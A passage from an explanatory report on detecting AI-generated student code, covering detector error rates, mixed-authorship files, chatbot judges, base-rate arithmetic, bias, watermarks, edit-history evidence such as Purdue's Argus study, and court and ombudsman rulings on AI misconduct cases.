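Hoq and colleagues warn that their classifiers may have overfitted to the problems in the training data. They split the programs at random, so the training and test sets covered the same ten problems, with hundreds of ChatGPT answers to each problem. A preference for the ternary operator, for example, is a useful clue when the task involves choosing between values. It is no use on an assignment about reading a file, and it would mislead in a class whose lecturer had just taught the operator.

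In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) measured how badly detectors do on unfamiliar code. The benchmark has two million programs, with code from 77 models in nine programming languages. For the basic task of telling human code from machine code, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithm puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages, other kinds of program or both. They report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes, so a perfect detector scores 1.

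| Test programs | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar kind of program | 0.63 |
| New language, familiar kind of program | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new kind of program | 0.20 |
| New language, new kind of program | 0.21 |

Random guessing scored 0.46 on the whole test set. A detector can do worse than guessing when the patterns it learned are misleading on the code being tested. For example, research code often has long explanatory comments while puzzle solutions have few, so a detector that associates comments with AI will label human-written research code as AI-generated. The averages include some weak detectors, and Orel and colleagues weren't trying to build the best one possible, but no detector they trained for this task beat guessing.

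The newer detector from Xu and colleagues shows the same gap. On an outside collection, DroidCollection, their best version caught 14.5% of the AI-involved programs at a 1% false positive rate. When trained on DroidCollection's own examples, with nothing else changed, the same design caught 94%. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of what the detector learned was specific to how the collection was assembled.

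New models caused the detector fewer problems than new material. Xu and colleagues tested it on code from four models it had never seen, generated with the same procedure, and the macro-F1 was 0.894, against 0.891 for the familiar models. A detector can therefore remain useful when students switch to a different chatbot. MBZUAI describes a similar pattern for programming languages. Training on C or C++ carried over fairly well to Java, which has similar syntax, and less well to Python.

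A department that sets the same assignments every year could therefore train a useful detector on its old submissions, much as Ramachandra and colleagues intend. The accuracy it measured would apply to those assignments. For a new assignment, or a commercial detector trained on code from elsewhere, the department would have no measured error rate for its own students. It could estimate how often the detector wrongly flags students' own work by running it on programs they had written under supervision.

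### Programs that are only partly AI-generated

Most of these experiments compare programs written entirely by a person with programs written entirely by a model, but students often submit a mix of the two. If a model wrote ten lines of a 100-line file, those lines have little effect on an average over the whole file. They are also harder to recognise, because a model that can see the student's code imitates its names and layout.

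Xu and colleagues tested detection on mixed files by having models complete a human file or fill in gaps in its middle. Their averaged token score reached a macro-F1 of about 0.89 on programs written from a specification, but fell to 0.50 on completed files and 0.45 on filled gaps. Labelling every file human would have scored about 0.39 on each. Analysing the file in blocks of eight lines raised the results to 0.61 and 0.50. No method scored much above 0.51 on mixed files in which less than a fifth of the lines were AI-generated. Sağlam and Schmid describe an older detector, based on 34 features of a program, that also became much less effective when students used AI for only part of the work. The organisers of SemEval-2026, a research competition, made mixed code and deliberately disguised code a separate task, according to Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*.

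Some detectors highlight the individual lines they attribute to a model. *HybridCodeAuthorship* (Patterson, Wang and Faulkner, 2026) tests this on Python files in which human and AI lines alternate, to imitate how professionals use coding assistants. The better of two leading detectors reached an F1 score of only 0.56 on single lines. Xu and colleagues later reached 0.625, but their detector was close to chance at ranking AI lines above human ones.

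False alarms are also far more common at this level. On 19,445 files from before 2022, which Xu and colleagues treat as human-written, their detectors wrongly flagged 0.55% to 0.81% of whole files, but 9% to 10% of blocks and 17% of lines. At that rate, a student who wrote a 100-line program unaided would have about 17 lines flagged. A lecturer should not use these flags to work out what percentage of a submission is AI-generated, even though applying a penalty table like the University of Oxford's may require one.

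### Asking a language model to judge

The cheapest method is to paste a program into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, tried this with two C exercises from a first-year engineering course in Auckland, using 1,071 student programs and 600 by the model GPT-4o. When they demanded a yes or no, the judging model rarely accused students, but it also missed most of the AI code:

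| Source of the program | "Yes" answers, exercise 1 | "Yes" answers, exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o, given only the exercise | 5.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to make beginners' mistakes | 9.7% | 35.3% |

They also asked for the percentage likelihood that each program was AI-generated. GPT-4o's programs averaged between 80% and 91%, higher than the students' programs, so the percentages gave some information about authorship. But the students' programs averaged 60% on one exercise and 73% on the other. A lecturer who read "73% likely" as a probability would conclude that the typical student had probably cheated. The percentages can only rank programs, and a score means little until it is compared with scores for work of known origin.

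Chatbots can make the opposite error and attribute human-written prose about computing to AI. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) tested three models on 25 passages from textbooks, papers and teaching materials that predated 2020. GPT-4 Turbo attributed 22 of them to AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8 and Claude 4 Sonnet 7. GPT-4 Turbo reported 85% to 95% confidence in each mistake.

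One advantage of a judging model is that it needs no training on a particular course. On Orel and colleagues' test of unfamiliar languages and programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a macro-F1 of 0.62 when it reasoned step by step, well above every detector they had trained. All these judges are now old, and current models may do better, but that would have to be shown on student code, at a known false positive rate, before anyone relied on them.

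Baek and colleagues trained their detector to explain its verdicts, and instructors who checked the explanations found them informative. An explanation gives an instructor something specific to discuss with the student, such as an unusual function. But a human could also have written code with the features it describes, and a model can produce equally fluent reasons for a wrong verdict.

Lecturers aren't obviously better than detectors at recognising AI-generated code. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 study, instructors and teaching assistants looked at 32 solutions, some by students and some by AI. They were right 69% of the time and had a false positive rate of 22%. Results varied widely between participants, 70% of whom found the task very time-consuming.

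### What a flag means in a class of 500

Even with known error rates, a lecturer can't tell how far to trust a flag without an idea of how many students used AI. If b is the base rate, d the share of AI-generated programs that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-generated programs and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. In a class of 500 where 10% used AI, it would flag 45 of the 50 students who used AI and about 23 of the 450 who didn't, so about a third of the flagged students would be innocent. If 45% of the class had used AI, the same detector would flag about 203 users and 14 innocent students, and about 94% of its flags would be right.

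Both base rates are plausible. Ramachandra and colleagues report that instructors cited about 10–15% of some 350 students in one course for taking code from language models, while Baek and colleagues' detector flagged over 40% of submissions in 2024. Neither figure is a true base rate, because the first leaves out students nobody caught and the second includes the detector's mistakes.

The next table applies the formula to two real detectors as well, assuming that their measured error rates held in the classroom.

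| Detector | Flags that are right if 10% used AI | Flags that are right if 45% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 67% | 94% |
| Catches 48%, wrongly flags 1% (Xu and colleagues' best average) | 84% | 98% |
| Catches 36%, wrongly flags 35% (GLTR, as Pan and colleagues tested it) | 10% | 46% |

Where AI use is rare, the accuracy of a detector's flags depends more on a low false positive rate than on a high detection rate. The detector in the second row misses over half of the AI users, but its flags are more likely to be correct than those of the first. GLTR's flags are correct about as often as flags assigned at random.

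An innocent student has the same 5% risk of a false flag in both classes. In the class with heavy AI use, a panel would be right to think that most flagged students are guilty. Using this to judge an individual raises a fairness problem, because it depends on how many classmates used AI, and the student has no way to rebut it.

Small error rates add up over a term. If a detector has a 1% false positive rate and a course has 13 weekly assignments, the chance that an innocent student gets at least one flag is

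1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

In a class with 450 innocent students, that is about 55 people. With a 5% false positive rate, the figure would be 49%, or about 219 people. This assumes that the flags are independent, which is unlikely because students keep their habits from week to week. The false flags would probably fall on fewer students, each of whom would get several. A lecturer might then take the fifth flag as confirmation of the first four, when all five had the same innocent cause.

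### Who gets flagged wrongly

The best-known evidence of bias concerns essays. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* describes a 2023 Stanford study in which detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American-born eighth-graders but labeled more than half of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. The article also reports false accusations against neurodivergent students and others who write in a plain or mechanical style. Scoring text by its predictability would produce this pattern, because people with smaller vocabularies tend to use more common words. CUNY Graduate Center's *Reflective Practice* cites a report that Black teenagers are twice as likely as white ones to have their work flagged, though this doesn't show how many of the flags were wrong.

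How far this applies to code is uncertain. Programs contain less English than essays, so a student's first language should matter less. But comments and variable names are usually in English, and Xu and colleagues' detector depended heavily on comments. Beginners who write short, conventional comments in a second language could be at risk for the same reason as essay writers. This is worth testing directly on student programs.

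Studies of code detectors suggest that false positives are more likely for people whose work is unusual for the training data. Xu and colleagues found that the false positive rate varied by programming language and was about ten times the overall rate for the worst language. A department that uses one threshold for every course would therefore expose students in some courses to far more false accusations than students in others. Orel and colleagues looked at programs that every one of their detectors had misclassified, and all were human programs attributed to AI. These programs had no obvious signs of machine authorship, such as wordy comments or repetitive structure, but they fell outside the range of human code that the detectors had learned from.

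In an introductory course, unusual code may well come from a student who could already program. Hoq and colleagues' classifiers treated the ternary operator as a sign of ChatGPT, and Chen and colleagues' markers included any Python feature that the course had not taught. A student who learned to program at school may use both. She should also be able to explain her code if the lecturer asks before accusing her.

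### Watermarks

The methods so far look for traces that a model leaves by accident. A watermark is a pattern that the model's maker adds on purpose. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the model's vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", before it picks each new token. The software then makes the green tokens a little more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In a text of T tokens without a watermark, about half should be green by chance. If G are green, the usual test statistic is

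z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

With 70 green tokens out of 100, z is (70 − 50) ÷ 5 = 4. A text without a watermark would score that high about once in 25,000 times. The maker can calculate this false positive rate in advance, which is an advantage over a classifier whose errors depend on its training data.

Code leaves much less room for the pattern, because the model often has only one sensible token to choose. Suppose a program has 40 tokens and the syntax or the task determines 30 of them. About 15 of those will be green by chance. Even if the model picks green for all of the other ten, only 25 of the 40 tokens are green, and z is about 1.6. Roughly 8% of programs without a watermark would score at least as high, so a test strict enough to protect honest students would miss this program.

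The student can also damage the pattern without understanding it. Renaming a variable replaces every token that contained the name and changes which tokens count as green immediately afterwards. Leinonen and Denny cite research that found watermarks very fragile in generated code. A more basic problem, according to Burger and colleagues, is that only the maker of a model can add the watermark, and the models students would use don't have one. Even if the largest companies agreed to watermark the code their models generate, a student could download a model without a watermark and run it on her own computer.

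## What can prove AI use in a misconduct case

In a copying case, a lecturer can compare two programs, and the accused student can see exactly what she has to explain. If a model wrote the program, the lecturer usually has no original to compare it with. A German university faced this problem in 2023, after accusing an applicant of submitting an AI-written essay. According to VG München's *Beschluss v. 28.11.2023* (2023), a decision by Munich's administrative court, the university argued that nobody could produce an original text in such a case, because ChatGPT writes new text itself. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect and can include records of how the student made the file, her answers to questions about it, and comparisons with her other work.

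### What examiners at Oxford have to show

The University of Oxford's disciplinary procedure is still written for cases where a source exists. An examiner who refers a case for investigation must supply a detailed analysis, the sources of any suspected plagiarism, a marked-up copy of the work, the student's signed declaration of authorship and the assignment instructions. The university sends incomplete reports back. The source of copied code might be a classmate's file or a web page, but when the code was generated, an examiner can supply everything on the list except the source. A reference solution from a model cannot serve as the source, because the student did not copy from it.

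The university's standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means a charge is proved if the student more likely than not did what it describes. The university usually has the burden of proof, though a student may have to support her own claims, for example that she wrote the program in a different editor and pasted it in. Earlier findings against her normally stay out of the file until the panel has decided whether she broke the rules, but the university can include them sooner if they show a "propensity for particular conduct".

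The University of Oxford's *AI use in summative assessment* allows staff to identify suspected AI use only through marking or with detection tools that the university has endorsed. It had endorsed none when it last updated the policy page, on 27 October 2025. A review was due in July 2026, and the disciplinary procedure revised in September 2026 allows endorsed tools in investigations of research theses but doesn't name any. The policy's limit stops a lecturer from starting a case with a score from a free website, which is sensible given how often detectors misjudge code. A lecturer who notices something odd while marking can still act on it.

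### Records of how a program was made

Evidence of how a student worked is easier to collect for programs than for most essays, because many courses already have students write code in systems that save successive versions. Those versions can show whether a program developed gradually, through failed tests and fixes, or appeared all at once.

Beal, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping into Student Behavior Insights to detect struggle in CS programming assignments*, give examples from a Java course with 73 students. They work for zyBooks, which sells the software that recorded the data. One student spent 37 minutes on a Fibonacci exercise, ran the program dozens of times and made logical changes between runs. The student pasted only once, to move a line of existing code.

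Another student finished 22 of 44 exercises in a minute or less, and pasted text made up 74% of the characters entered, compared with 14% for the first student. This student would delete the template, paste a complete program with detailed comments, and remove the comments before submitting it. Once, the student pasted the assignment instructions into the program file and immediately deleted them, an easy mistake for someone who had just copied them into a chatbot. A lecturer could not have seen any of this from the submitted files alone.

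The software flagged the first student too, for running and submitting the program unusually often and spending unusually long on it. Beal and colleagues suspect that ordinary work had become unusual because most of the class had used outside sources. That flag is a good reason not to treat a difference from the class average as suspicious in itself. The researchers also identified 39 students who began an exercise themselves and then pasted in code that seemed to come from elsewhere, but they had no independent confirmation that these students used AI.

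A paste in the edit history shows only that text came from somewhere else, which could be another editor, the assignment handout or the student's own earlier work. A gradual history doesn't prove that the student wrote the code, because a student can retype generated code by hand, and a coding agent can build a program in small steps, testing as it goes. Saved versions can still help an innocent student, who may have no better way to show that the work is hers.

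### The Argus study at Purdue

*Argus* reports on a much larger use of process evidence, in a C programming course at Purdue University. Students write their programs on a university server, knowing that it saves a version each time they run the official tests. The software, also called Argus, checks the saved versions for language features the course has not taught, comments that name an AI model, very short working times and sudden large additions. It combines these signs into a weighted score. Staff set the weights partly by having current models solve old assignments and noting which habits appeared in the code.

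The score depends on what the rest of the class does. Argus subtracts the usual level of each sign and gives less weight to signs that many students share, so a feature that an assignment calls for stops counting. This protects honest students, but a model's habits will also count for less as more of the class uses that model. Staff can also follow the score over time, and a sharp fall just before the deadline may mean that a student removed suspicious-looking code.

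The researchers ran Argus on six spring terms taught by the same instructor, covering 3,893 student-semesters (one student in one term) and 42,695 submissions. They compared each student's average Argus score with their supervised exam results. A correlation of −1 would mean that exam results fell in a perfectly straight line as Argus scores rose, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Spring term | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam results |
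|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.161 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.244 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.450 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.537 |

In spring 2026, three staff members also reviewed the students with the 300 highest scores overall and anyone in the top 150 on a single assignment. Each judged the evidence independently before they met to agree on a decision. They found enough evidence to pursue cases against 267 of the 584 students who had completed the first exam, or 45.7%. These students averaged 61.9% across the three exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, and those with eight or more averaged 54.4%.

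Staff ran MOSS on the same submissions and found only two or three suspicious student-to-student cases per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years. A department that relied on MOSS alone might have concluded that cheating had almost disappeared.

### What the exam gap leaves open

The researchers had no independent way to know which of the Purdue students used AI, so they could not measure how often the reviewers were right. They argue that the exam results support the flags, because students who had models write their homework would learn less. But weaker students may also be more likely to ask a model for help, and they would have done worse in the exams anyway. A correlation of −0.537 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in exam results (0.537² ≈ 0.29).

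The exam gap is also a poor check on false flags, because wrongly flagging even 10% of the group would barely change its average. If 27 of the 267 flagged students were innocent and averaged 73.5%, like the students nobody flagged, the other 240 would have averaged 60.6%, only 1.3 points below the whole flagged group's 61.9%.

The results from before ChatGPT are better support for Argus. Scores were close to zero in 2020 and 2022, which suggests that the software rarely gives high scores to students working without these models. The slightly positive correlation in 2020 also counts against the idea that the signs just pick out weak programmers. But staff did not review students from those years by hand, so the study has no false positive rate for the human decisions. Staff could estimate one by mixing histories from 2022 with the others without telling reviewers which they were. Almost any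 2022 student the reviewers flagged would be a mistake. The scores would also need to be hidden from reviewers, who in 2026 worked down a list ranked by Argus.

*Argus* acknowledges that high scores can also go to experienced programmers who use features the course has not taught and to students who write code in another editor and paste it in. Staff found too little evidence to pursue four of the 150 highest-scoring students. Some had pasted text from the assignment description, and others had used untaught features consistently enough to suggest prior programming experience. The median review took about a minute and a half, which is enough time to notice a comment naming ChatGPT but hardly enough to rule out that a student drafts her programs elsewhere. Ruling that out may require asking her.

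Several signs can also have one innocent cause. Suppose one honest student in ten pastes in a finished program, and one in ten appears to finish far too quickly. If the two signs were independent, only one student in 100 would show both. But a student who drafts in another editor will probably show both every time, so the true share could be close to one in ten. Argus combines sudden additions with short working times, and a reviewer could easily treat them as two separate pieces of evidence.

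The Purdue researchers reply that the score only sorts cases for review and is never evidence of misconduct. They say reviewers gave students "extreme benefit of the doubt" because a false accusation can do lasting harm. This answers the objection that software should not decide cases. It is less convincing as a defence of the 45.7%, because the reviewers could correct a misreading of the records that had produced the scores but had no other source of information. The study does not report how many of the 267 students admitted using AI or how many the university found responsible.

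### Leftover text and admissions

A student may accidentally copy text that points more directly to a model, such as a comment with the model's name or an offer to explain the code further. This text is strong evidence that some of the file came from a chatbot, though it doesn't show how much. But a comment like "ChatGPT wrote this function" may be an honest disclosure, because many universities tell students to name the model they used.

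A student's admission usually settles whether they used AI, leaving only the questions of what they used it for and whether they had permission. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes one such case in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025). A student told examiners in a viva (oral examination) that AI had helped write their dissertation. The university required students to declare any AI use, but the student had left it off the form. The university gave the dissertation zero, and the OIA rejected the student's complaint.

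An admission can be as vague as a disclosure note, so in a programming case the panel should ask which parts the model wrote and check the answer against saved versions of the code. It should also consider why the student admitted it. At Oxford, an early admission can reduce the penalty, and a student who accepts the charge and the proposed penalty without a hearing cannot be expelled. These incentives are reasonable for a guilty student, but they might also lead an innocent student who expects to lose to make a false admission.

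### Asking a student to explain the code

A viva tests whether a student understands her program, which doesn't establish who wrote it. A student who generated her code with AI can study it the night before. One who wrote hers unaided may be unable to explain, two months later, why a loop starts at 1 instead of 0, and nerves or answering in a second language can make her answers worse.

Delay was an issue in another OIA case. A university called an international student to a viva because Turnitin, a program that checks submitted work, had reported substantial AI-generated content in their coursework. It concluded that the student did not understand the work well and had not shown that they wrote it. The student received zero and had to resubmit. They appealed, saying that the long gap since submission had affected their recall, and that they thought they could use the writing assistant Grammarly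 because English was not their first language. The OIA found the complaint justified.

A student at Oxford could face a similar delay. The university can normally act on conduct from up to six months before the report, and it aims to finish considering the case itself within another 90 days. Utah State avoided this delay by holding its interviews soon after each deadline. A lecturer who suspects a program should therefore ask the student about it as soon as possible, even if a formal hearing comes much later.

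A transcript lets a later panel judge the student's answers directly. In a third OIA case, a panel read the full transcript of a student's viva and decided that the student had used AI without acknowledgement and colluded with somebody else. The panel required the student to retake the module without a cap on the mark. The OIA found the complaint partly justified.

Oxford records its interviews and lets students correct the transcript. Students do not have to answer questions, but a panel can take a refusal into account. However, the university usually asks accused students to respond in writing. A written answer is much less useful here, because a student who used a model to write the program could also use it to write the explanation.

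Besides asking what a line of code does, the examiner might ask the student to change the program to handle a new kind of input, or to say where she learned a feature that the course didn't cover. A good answer about the feature may explain what made the program suspicious. A poor answer adds weight to other evidence, but is not a safe basis for finding misconduct on its own.

### What courts review

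Courts generally ask whether the university followed its own procedures and had a reasonable basis for its finding, rather than deciding for themselves whether the student used AI. The cases below concern essays, exams and a film script, not code, but a programming case could involve the same kinds of proof.

**A document history and an admission.** In *Harris v. Adams*, the parents of a pupil at Hingham High School in Massachusetts sued over a history project. Their son and a partner had submitted a script for a short documentary without mentioning AI. The teacher said she had allowed AI for brainstorming but not for the script. The school gave the boy zero for two of the project's six parts and a Saturday detention, and let him start again on a new topic. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024), a federal magistrate judge refused to order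 the school to raise his grade and clear his record while the case continued.

The school's handbook defined plagiarism as using the language and thoughts "of another author", and the parents argued that an AI model is not an author. Levenson did not think he had to settle this, because school rules need not be as precise as criminal law. He pointed out that nobody is sure who wrote the Bible or the works of Homer, yet students know they cannot copy them without credit. The school had also found two other breaches, using unauthorised technology and seeking an unfair advantage, which would stand even if the plagiarism finding failed.

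The evidence was unusually complete. Turnitin flagged the script as AI-generated. The document's history then showed that large parts had been pasted in and that the boy had spent about 52 minutes in the file, while other students had spent seven to nine hours. The history alone could have meant that he wrote the script elsewhere. But the script also cited books that did not exist, and he admitted copying text from Grammarly, which can generate prose as well as correct it. His parents' lawyer questioned the accuracy of the detection tools, but by then nobody disputed that he had used AI. Levenson's findings were preliminary, and he decided only that the school could reasonably conclude what it did.

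**The graders' judgement.** The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an exam he took in August 2024. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the exam instructions banned AI tools, so the case did not depend on the definition of plagiarism. Yang denied using any AI tools. Brown reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (2026) that one of the four graders ran the exam questions through an AI program and found its answers similar to his.

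The hearing panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI-written work, not on AI detectors. It also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistencies in Yang's testimony, and unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI. In February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals held that substantial evidence supported the finding. It also rejected his procedural complaints, noting that he had months of notice and a full hearing at which he could challenge the evidence, as Brown reports. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that a federal judge had already dismissed a separate claim, finding no evidence that the expulsion lacked a rational basis.

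The ruling shows that a university can win without a detector or an original text. It gives weaker support to the idea that graders can reliably recognise AI, because the appeal court asked whether the panel had enough evidence and did not test the graders' accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tested programming staff, the staff were often wrong. The odd sources and inconsistent testimony were better evidence, since Yang could see them and try to explain them.

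Adelphi University lost a court case over a misconduct finding that relied mainly on an AI detector score. A first-year student, Orion Newby, submitted a history essay in 2024, and Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. He denied having AI write it and sent the university results from two other detectors that had classified it as human-written. The university found him responsible and required him to attend a plagiarism workshop. In January 2026 a New York trial judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to remove it from his record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

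The professor who reported Newby later wrote that he expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and suggested that Newby remind the office that AI did not write the essay. Marber held that this undermined the case against Newby. Her other reasons were that the university had ignored Newby's detector results, denied him the adviser that its own code promised, and let the same official issue the finding and hear the appeal.

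The panel had to consider all three results, though it could then have decided that none of them was worth much. She did not decide who wrote the essay, whether Turnitin is accurate or whether undisclosed AI use counts as plagiarism, and she did not find that the other two detectors were right.

Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) reports that the OIA told universities to keep the limitations of AI detectors in mind and to consider whether these tools are biased against disabled students and those whose first language is not English. The OIA accepts that universities can either write a separate AI policy or add guidance on AI to their existing misconduct rules. When it published its *Casework note*, it had still received few complaints about AI, and almost all came from students who had gone through misconduct proceedings.

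**Comparison with other work.** German administrative courts have accepted a form of proof that suits cases where no copied source can be found. The university has the burden of proving deception, but it can rely on *Anscheinsbeweis*, or prima facie proof. The university first shows circumstances that typically indicate cheating. The student can then rebut this by showing that another explanation is a real possibility. *Täuschung durch KI-Einsatz bei universitären Prüfungen* (2024) ("Deception through the use of AI in university examinations"), a set of slides from Germany's research network DFN, explains how this worked in the 2023 Munich case. The essay differed significantly from other applicants' essays or from the applicant's own earlier work, and the court considered the professor qualified to judge this. Detection software played only a minor part.

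The university argued that only exceptional ability could explain the essay, and that an essay he had submitted with an earlier application was at a very different level. It also said the case was not about plagiarism, and that it didn't matter whether AI had written all or only part of the essay. On that view the charge was deception, so nobody had to decide whether a model can be a source.

In May 2024, the same court rejected another applicant's urgent request for a place on a master's course (VG München, *Erfolgloser Eilantrag auf Zulassung zu einem Masterstudiengang*, 2024). It held that a university may require an admission essay that follows the rules of good academic practice, and that software can contribute to prima facie proof if lecturers experienced in such checks examine the essay independently. This is stricter than relying on a detector score, as long as the lecturers reach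 their own view before they see the score.

Comparing a submission with a student's other work can mislead when the two were written under different conditions. In a Hamburg school case, described in an order from Justiz Hamburg (2025), an English teacher became suspicious because a pupil's reading log, which pupils could work on at home, had much better spelling and grammar than a class test on the same book eleven days later. Programmers also write worse code on paper and under time pressure than in an editor that underlines their mistakes, so some gap between homework and exams is normal. A fairer comparison would be to have the student write a similar routine in her usual editor, under supervision and with enough time.

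Comparisons with classmates are even riskier in beginners' courses, where some students can already program. Under the Munich approach, such a student could have to explain her work just because it differs so much from everyone else's. That should be easy if she has older programs to show, but much harder if she taught herself and kept nothing.
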